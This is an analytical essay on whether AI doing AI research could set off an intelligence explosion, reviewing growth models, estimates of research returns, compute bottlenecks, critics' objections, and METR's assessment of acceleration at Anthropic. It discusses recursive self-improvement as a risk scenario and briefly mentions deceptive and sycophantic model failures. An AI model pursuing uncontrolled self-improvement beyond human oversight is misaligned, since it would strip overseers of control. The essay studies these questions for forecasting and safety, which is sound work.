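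This limits what the successes can prove. Machines could have become very good at proofs even if their judgment never caught up, because proofs can be checked automatically. The Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, that every other human ability will follow. It would be more informative if models trained on code and proofs got better at choosing research problems without being graded on that. Some such transfer may already be happening. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He called it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, and those gaps are now harder to describe than simple errors.

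People also learn judgment from slow and unreliable feedback, so physics allows a system to do it. A scientist may see only a few dozen of her own projects succeed or fail in a career, yet some scientists become very good at choosing projects. AI systems trained with current methods don't learn as well from so few examples, which is Chollet's point about efficiency. If that doesn't change, AI systems might write all of a laboratory's code and run all of its experiments while people still decide which ones are worth running.

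## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

AI systems already help with AI research, so better systems lead to still better ones. This loop leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next improvement harder. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written that condition as equations and tried to estimate the numbers in them.

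### Capability raised to a power

Let a number A measure an AI system's capability. In the simplest model, A rises at a speed proportional to A raised to a fixed power p, the returns exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant. The growth rate, which is the speed of improvement as a fraction of A, is then kA^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate stays the same however capable the system becomes, and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. The doublings then get shorter so quickly that A reaches infinity by a fixed date, which is a finite-time singularity.

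The table follows three systems that start at 1 and at first grow at a rate of 100 percent a year.

| Returns exponent | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Infinite at year 2 |

For a system that starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p−1)) years. Jafari and colleagues use the same formula as an upper limit on the time to a singularity, since anything that always improves at least this fast must reach infinity by then. When k is 1, the singularity comes after two years if the exponent p is 1.5, ten years if it is 1.1, and a century if it is 1.01. A system with an exponent only slightly above 1 therefore grows almost exactly exponentially for a long time.

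### The equation for AI research

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The number λ, which is at most 1, measures the gain from parallel work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The number β, which is above zero, measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

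With a fixed number of researchers, the returns exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth slows. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the number of people had grown too.

The philosopher Toby Ord derives the version for AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes A to be the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much work they do per unit of compute. If C is the compute they run on, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

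dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the returns exponent is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI labour, which makes research 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling is 2^β times as hard. So each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The next table shows two cases with made-up values, where the first doubling takes a year in both.

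| | Explosive case | Fizzling case |
|---|---|---|
| λ, the gain from parallel work | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Returns exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 19 percent shorter | 23 percent longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 6.5 years |
| Time to become 1,024 times as efficient | 4.7 years | 30 years |
| Date of singularity | 5.3 years | Never |

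Ord writes r for the returns exponent, but many others write r for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values can differ. In the explosive case above, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6. The ratio also doesn't determine how sharply growth speeds up. If λ were 0.08 and β were 0.05, the ratio would still be 1.6, but each doubling would be only 2 percent shorter than the last.

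Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing amount of AI labour of fixed quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has a good model of this second kind of improvement yet.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

A rising growth rate doesn't always lead to a singularity. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three, yet it is finite at every date. Growth like this could happen if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. But few equations behave this way, and a small change in how fast ideas get harder to find would move growth out of this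 narrow range.

The range becomes much wider once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI model arrives in one step after months of work. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at time 1. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at the end of each of the first five years. It still grows faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite, because any finite period contains only finitely many rounds.

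Whether AI improving AI leads to a singularity, in which capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, depends partly on the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and a gain of only 1/n in the nth round is enough for a singularity.

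The theorem settles a mathematical question that has little practical importance. If the nth round takes 1/n years, more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. If each round made the system 1 percent better, the system would pass any physical limit within the decade, even without a singularity.

A floor on generation time has a similar effect. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the doublings of computing speed that Yudkowsky later used. They take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, so speed becomes infinite at year 4. If no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, the first five take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 years, and by year 4 the machines run at 32 times their starting speed. After that they become 16 times as fast every year. The floor removes the singularity, but growth is still far faster than with constant two-year doublings, which would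 make the machines only four times as fast by year 4.

Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better method of pre-training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a better scaffold can improve the same model's performance only so far, so the fastest improvement loops will probably stop producing gains first.

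He sketches an explosion in stages. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off at a ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict chaotic systems.
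- A machine can use only the matter and energy within reach, and spreading beyond the solar system is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below what some other design could do with the same compute.
- Training data leave out much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words.
- Flaws in the first self-improving system may stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

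An explosion could therefore stop well short of the most intelligent machine possible, and explosions that start from different points could end at different levels of intelligence.

### Loops through the whole economy

Fixed compute is a reasonable assumption for a few months, but over several years AI could also help produce more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation to an economy with several kinds of research and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI does research on software and chips, and progress in one field helps research in others. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

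To quantify this condition, they need the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each kind of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. In a column for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. If AI did 8 percent, long-run growth would double. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere. In their simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

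These thresholds are low because the basic model assumes that more work on some tasks can always make up for less work on others. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by about six, and a further millionfold increase does so again. In practice, a million extra AI programmers may achieve nothing while a project waits for one person's approval. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and call the six-year result a "back-of-the-envelope" calibration that leaves them out. They also show that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Close to the threshold, though, the explosion might take many decades. They rightly describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

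### Estimates from past research

Nobody has measured λ and β separately with much confidence, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio of 2 means efficiency doubles twice every time research effort doubles.

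Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates made this way and adds his own estimate, in the last row of the table.

| Field | Best estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
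| Several fields of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Running finished language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the best estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The first estimate for computer vision comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson and Houlden also estimate a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

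Tadepalli's own ratio comes from two growth rates. The efficiency of running language models rose about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers at leading companies rose about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as research effort. If effort includes compute for experiments as well as people, it grew about threefold a year, which has a logarithm of 1.10, and the ratio falls to 0.84.

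Tadepalli also objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity. In Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the slower one limits the overall rate.

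To estimate capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Capability then improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

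A different calculation indicates that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability in points on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Its figures imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must roughly double research output, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point and rising.

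In their model, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. An improvement of 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. The feedback more than doubles the rate of progress, but it can't keep growth going without more people or chips. At a strength of 1 or above, the total would grow without limit, and progress would sustain itself.

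The gap between 0.6 and 1 is small compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the estimates they cite range from 1.5 to 10 times. If the figure were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the strength of the loop would be about 1.2. In a 2026 note for METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

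A feedback loop could also pass the threshold for an explosion for a while and then stall. Suppose running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Measurements made before the stall would look like the start of an explosion.

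Ord also points out that whether a process reaches a singularity depends on its returns at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. This limits what any measurement of this kind can show. Evidence that the returns exponent is above 1 today makes an explosion more likely, but returns could still fall later, and returns that are low today could rise. Mathematical models can therefore establish the conditions for an explosion, such as λ being greater than β with compute fixed, but not that those conditions hold or will continue to hold until machines are far more capable than people.

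### Whether a shortage of compute blocks the loop

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI supplies unlimited labour while the number of chips stays fixed, the outcome depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

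If a laboratory where labour and compute matter equally increases its labour 100-fold and keeps its compute fixed, its research effort rises 30-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and tenfold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort less than doubles, and adding more labour could never make it double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows what this means for Jones's equation. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still depends on whether λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

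Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. But the leading models also grew. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as those models, each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

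The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one company in one year, and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, and only 10 percent for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

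The main disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed supply of chips could support more and faster experiments over time. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't happen, because better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and a given supply of chips still allows the same number of full-size runs. Researchers could get around this limit by learning about large models from small ones. If they could predict the results of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. Human researchers already do this to some extent, and AI researchers might do it better, but nobody knows the method's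 limits.

If compute does block the software loop, an intelligence explosion might require better chips or more of them. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80 percent for one in which AI increases chip production. This last loop would be much slower than a software explosion because it depends on building factories.

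Extra labour might also contribute less than these models assume. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research without setting off an explosion, because adding agents and compute leads to more repetition and wasted work. In Jones's equation, this would mean λ is low, or falls as the number of agents rises. This would seriously hinder any plan that relies on running millions of copies of the same model, since copies tend to have the same ideas.

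### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most systematic case against these growth assumptions. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they exceeded people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. His arguments put the burden of proof on those who expect this, but he says explicitly that they don't make it physically impossible.

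Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as high after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a growth curve will continue. It counts for less against the much weaker claim of an explosion that improves machines a thousandfold and then stops.

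Second, good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

But his chip example supports the other side. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, for a total of roughly 21 doublings, while research effort doubled about four times, an 18-fold increase. The ratio λ/β was therefore about 5. If each improvement in chips had also increased the number of researchers proportionately, progress would have sped up enormously. Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

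Third, a single bottleneck can slow everything down. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This rules out a singularity wherever some step can't get quicker. But Ord points out that AI progress at ten times the present speed would fit a decade's advances into each year, which he thinks would be dangerous even if the growth never accelerated further.

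Fourth, physical constraints such as heat, the size of atoms and the cost of factories eventually limit growth, although a great deal of growth is physically possible before then.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

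This depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, as Ord notes, and neither description is more correct. For an intelligence explosion, the useful measure is how much each gain adds to the output of AI research, which chess ratings don't show. Thorstad is right that people who believe in an explosion have to show how large that effect is, and the estimates of research returns are the best attempts so far.

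Thorstad also rejects the main opposing arguments. He replies that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom argued that improvement would be easy for a time, for example because a system could learn from a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue through many rounds. His criticism is fair, because neither argument includes a value for β, and without one we cannot tell whether to expect a long explosion or a short burst.

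### Naam's case and Patel's replies

Ramez Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect an explosion soon. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that impressive gains on AI's internal measures translate into much smaller gains in real research, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Since ideas are getting harder to find, better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. On this view, much of AI's help to researchers goes into maintaining the growth rate, so large productivity gains for engineers needn't lead to any acceleration.

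Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. Feedback that weak would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. Naam takes his equations from Cunningham and colleagues but puts different numbers into them. With their numbers, the loop would have to be less than twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and METR's later measurements at Anthropic are directly relevant to that claim.

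In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered objections to his own essay, and several of his answers bear on Naam's case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that today's AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks AI research is unusually easy to check. A model's error in predicting unseen text is an exact measure of progress in pre-training, and researchers can also time how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic objected that defining a measure nobody can cheat is most of the work. That problem is serious for judging intelligence in general, but less so for efficiency, the quantity in Jones's equation, because reaching the same prediction error with less compute is a clear target.

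Patel also answers the worry that a lack of data will stall progress. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other subjects, so AI systems that are good at AI research could probably do it too. Patel also responds to critics who say that such systems would improve only at narrow tasks. He argues that advances in AI tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images.

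These are good reasons to think that AI could take over AI research. They don't show that the research would then accelerate, because full automation is compatible with a returns exponent below 1. But Patel's forecast doesn't require acceleration. He expects as much progress in a single year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and a large enough one-time increase in the number of researchers might achieve this even if returns diminish.

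For example, suppose automation suddenly provides 100 times as many researchers in the earlier fizzling case, where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then gradually slows. By the time it returns to its original rate, about four years later, the AI systems are more than 2,000 times as efficient as at the start.

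## Observations and experiments on AI doing AI research

AI developers now use their own models to build the next ones, so people can look directly for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Observers inside a company can follow real research done with the most capable models, but they can't repeat the same year of work without AI to find out how much the AI contributed. Researchers running experiments can compare work done with and without AI, but only on tasks small enough to repeat, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear.

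### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

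The code figures are counts, but the 26 percent comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models give Claude too much credit, the figures for both months are too high, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. In July, when Anthropic was reporting an eightfold increase in code, a researcher at METR (2026) tried to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, or about 2.8. By the same formula, 45 times as much code gives 6.7 times as much output. Others at METR dispute the assumptions, including that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.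 That seems doubtful, because code now takes so little effort to produce that people will generate it for ideas they would once have considered not worth the trouble.

Anthropic's employees gave an even higher figure in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated this as very loose evidence. Working faster also doesn't mean achieving proportionately more. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in May, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

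### METR's measurement of the pace

The most detailed outside investigation of AI doing AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

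The published part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks by assigning each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty that together best fit all the results. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which affect how much an improvement at the top of the scale counts compared with one lower down. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to the time horizon trend therefore applies here too, since nobody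 knows whether equal steps on the index are equal improvements.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the apparent speed-up isn't real.

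Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could reasonably suggest that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about six points above Anthropic's earlier trend, or around five months of progress at the old pace, but Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

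METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought "about twice as fast" was likely, but METR said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase in speed as of October 2026. If the speed has doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

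Interviews support the view that AI has changed how people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

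Training compute is only part of what a company uses, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

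Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, and the company responds by quadrupling their compute. Software progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times. If we divide the speedup in proportion to the exponents, AI accounts for 55 percent of it. Multiplying this by METR's 80 percent puts AI's share of the acceleration at 44 percent.

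This is a good objection, but it assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute that much at a steady price. If chips are scarce, the company will have added fewer of them, and more of the progress is due to AI. Whether to count the added chips also depends on the question. If a company buys chips because AI has made them more useful, AI is still speeding up its progress. But a test of whether better software can drive an explosion on a fixed supply of chips has to exclude those purchases.

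Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, comes close to the employees' twelvefold figure by a different method. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress. Suppose, for example, that they used to provide 60 percent of it and larger training runs 40 percent. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling the rate of progress from 100 to 200 requires algorithms to contribute 160 instead of 60, so they have to improve 2.7 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about sevenfold.

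Cotra's range for this step is four- to ninefold, which she raises to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Tenfold is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but both figures are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute has grown faster too, the required increase in labour is smaller.

A new technique can also speed up progress without any automation of research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Reasoning models are a less likely explanation for what METR found, because developers were already releasing them during much of the earlier period. But another technique could have had a similar effect after October 2025, and the public evidence isn't detailed enough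 to rule that out.

### The redactions and the acceleration threshold

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published Anthropic's explanation, which was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, none of which it could describe publicly. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

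Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the two most important points, the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. They have some reason to, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. That risk gives it some incentive to be gentle, though its other publications have not been especially gentle.

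In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

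The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, so progress at twice that period's rate could still fall short of the threshold.

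At the beginning of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and doesn't by itself confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

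Anthropic had conflicting interests. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like rapid progress, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down. METR found that Anthropic had erred on the low side more than once in its risk reports, where a low figure is reassuring. The February report relied on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but objected that the survey was small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

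### Trials with programmers

Controlled tests show why self-reported gains from AI need checking. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

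The models of that period are now far behind current ones, so the 19 percent figure is mainly of historical interest. The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times is still relevant to the Slack polls at Anthropic. Even if those polls are wrong by a similar amount, a twelvefold gain would still be very large, but nobody has timed those employees with and without AI.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 and concluded the following February that the results were unreliable. A growing number of programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI made half of all programmers three times as fast and the other half only slightly faster, and the first half stayed away, the experiment would find only a slight improvement. For this reason, METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. It had also cut the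 pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. As AI gets more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so this kind of trial gets less reliable.

### Tests of AI researchers

Other experiments let AI agents do the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

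This is strong evidence that AI can carry out a full cycle of ordinary machine-learning research, from an idea to a measured improvement. The subject was safety, but researchers also improve capabilities by changing how a model is trained and then measuring its behavior. However, the conditions suited the agents well. People had already identified the failures and decided how to measure them, and experiments on small models take little compute, so an agent could try many methods and keep whichever scored best.

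The TASTE test, which Baig, Joren and Benton published the same month, examines the judgment that this setting left out. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its choices are compared with expert labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would average 50 percent, with a standard error of about five points on a test this small, so the best model scored only slightly higher than guessing often would. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

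Models had improved greatly at code and mathematics in those months, so these results count against the idea that research judgment improves automatically with those skills. But TASTE measures agreement with experts before anyone has done the research, and experts can be wrong about which projects will succeed. A better test would compare the models' choices with how the projects turned out, although it would take much longer.

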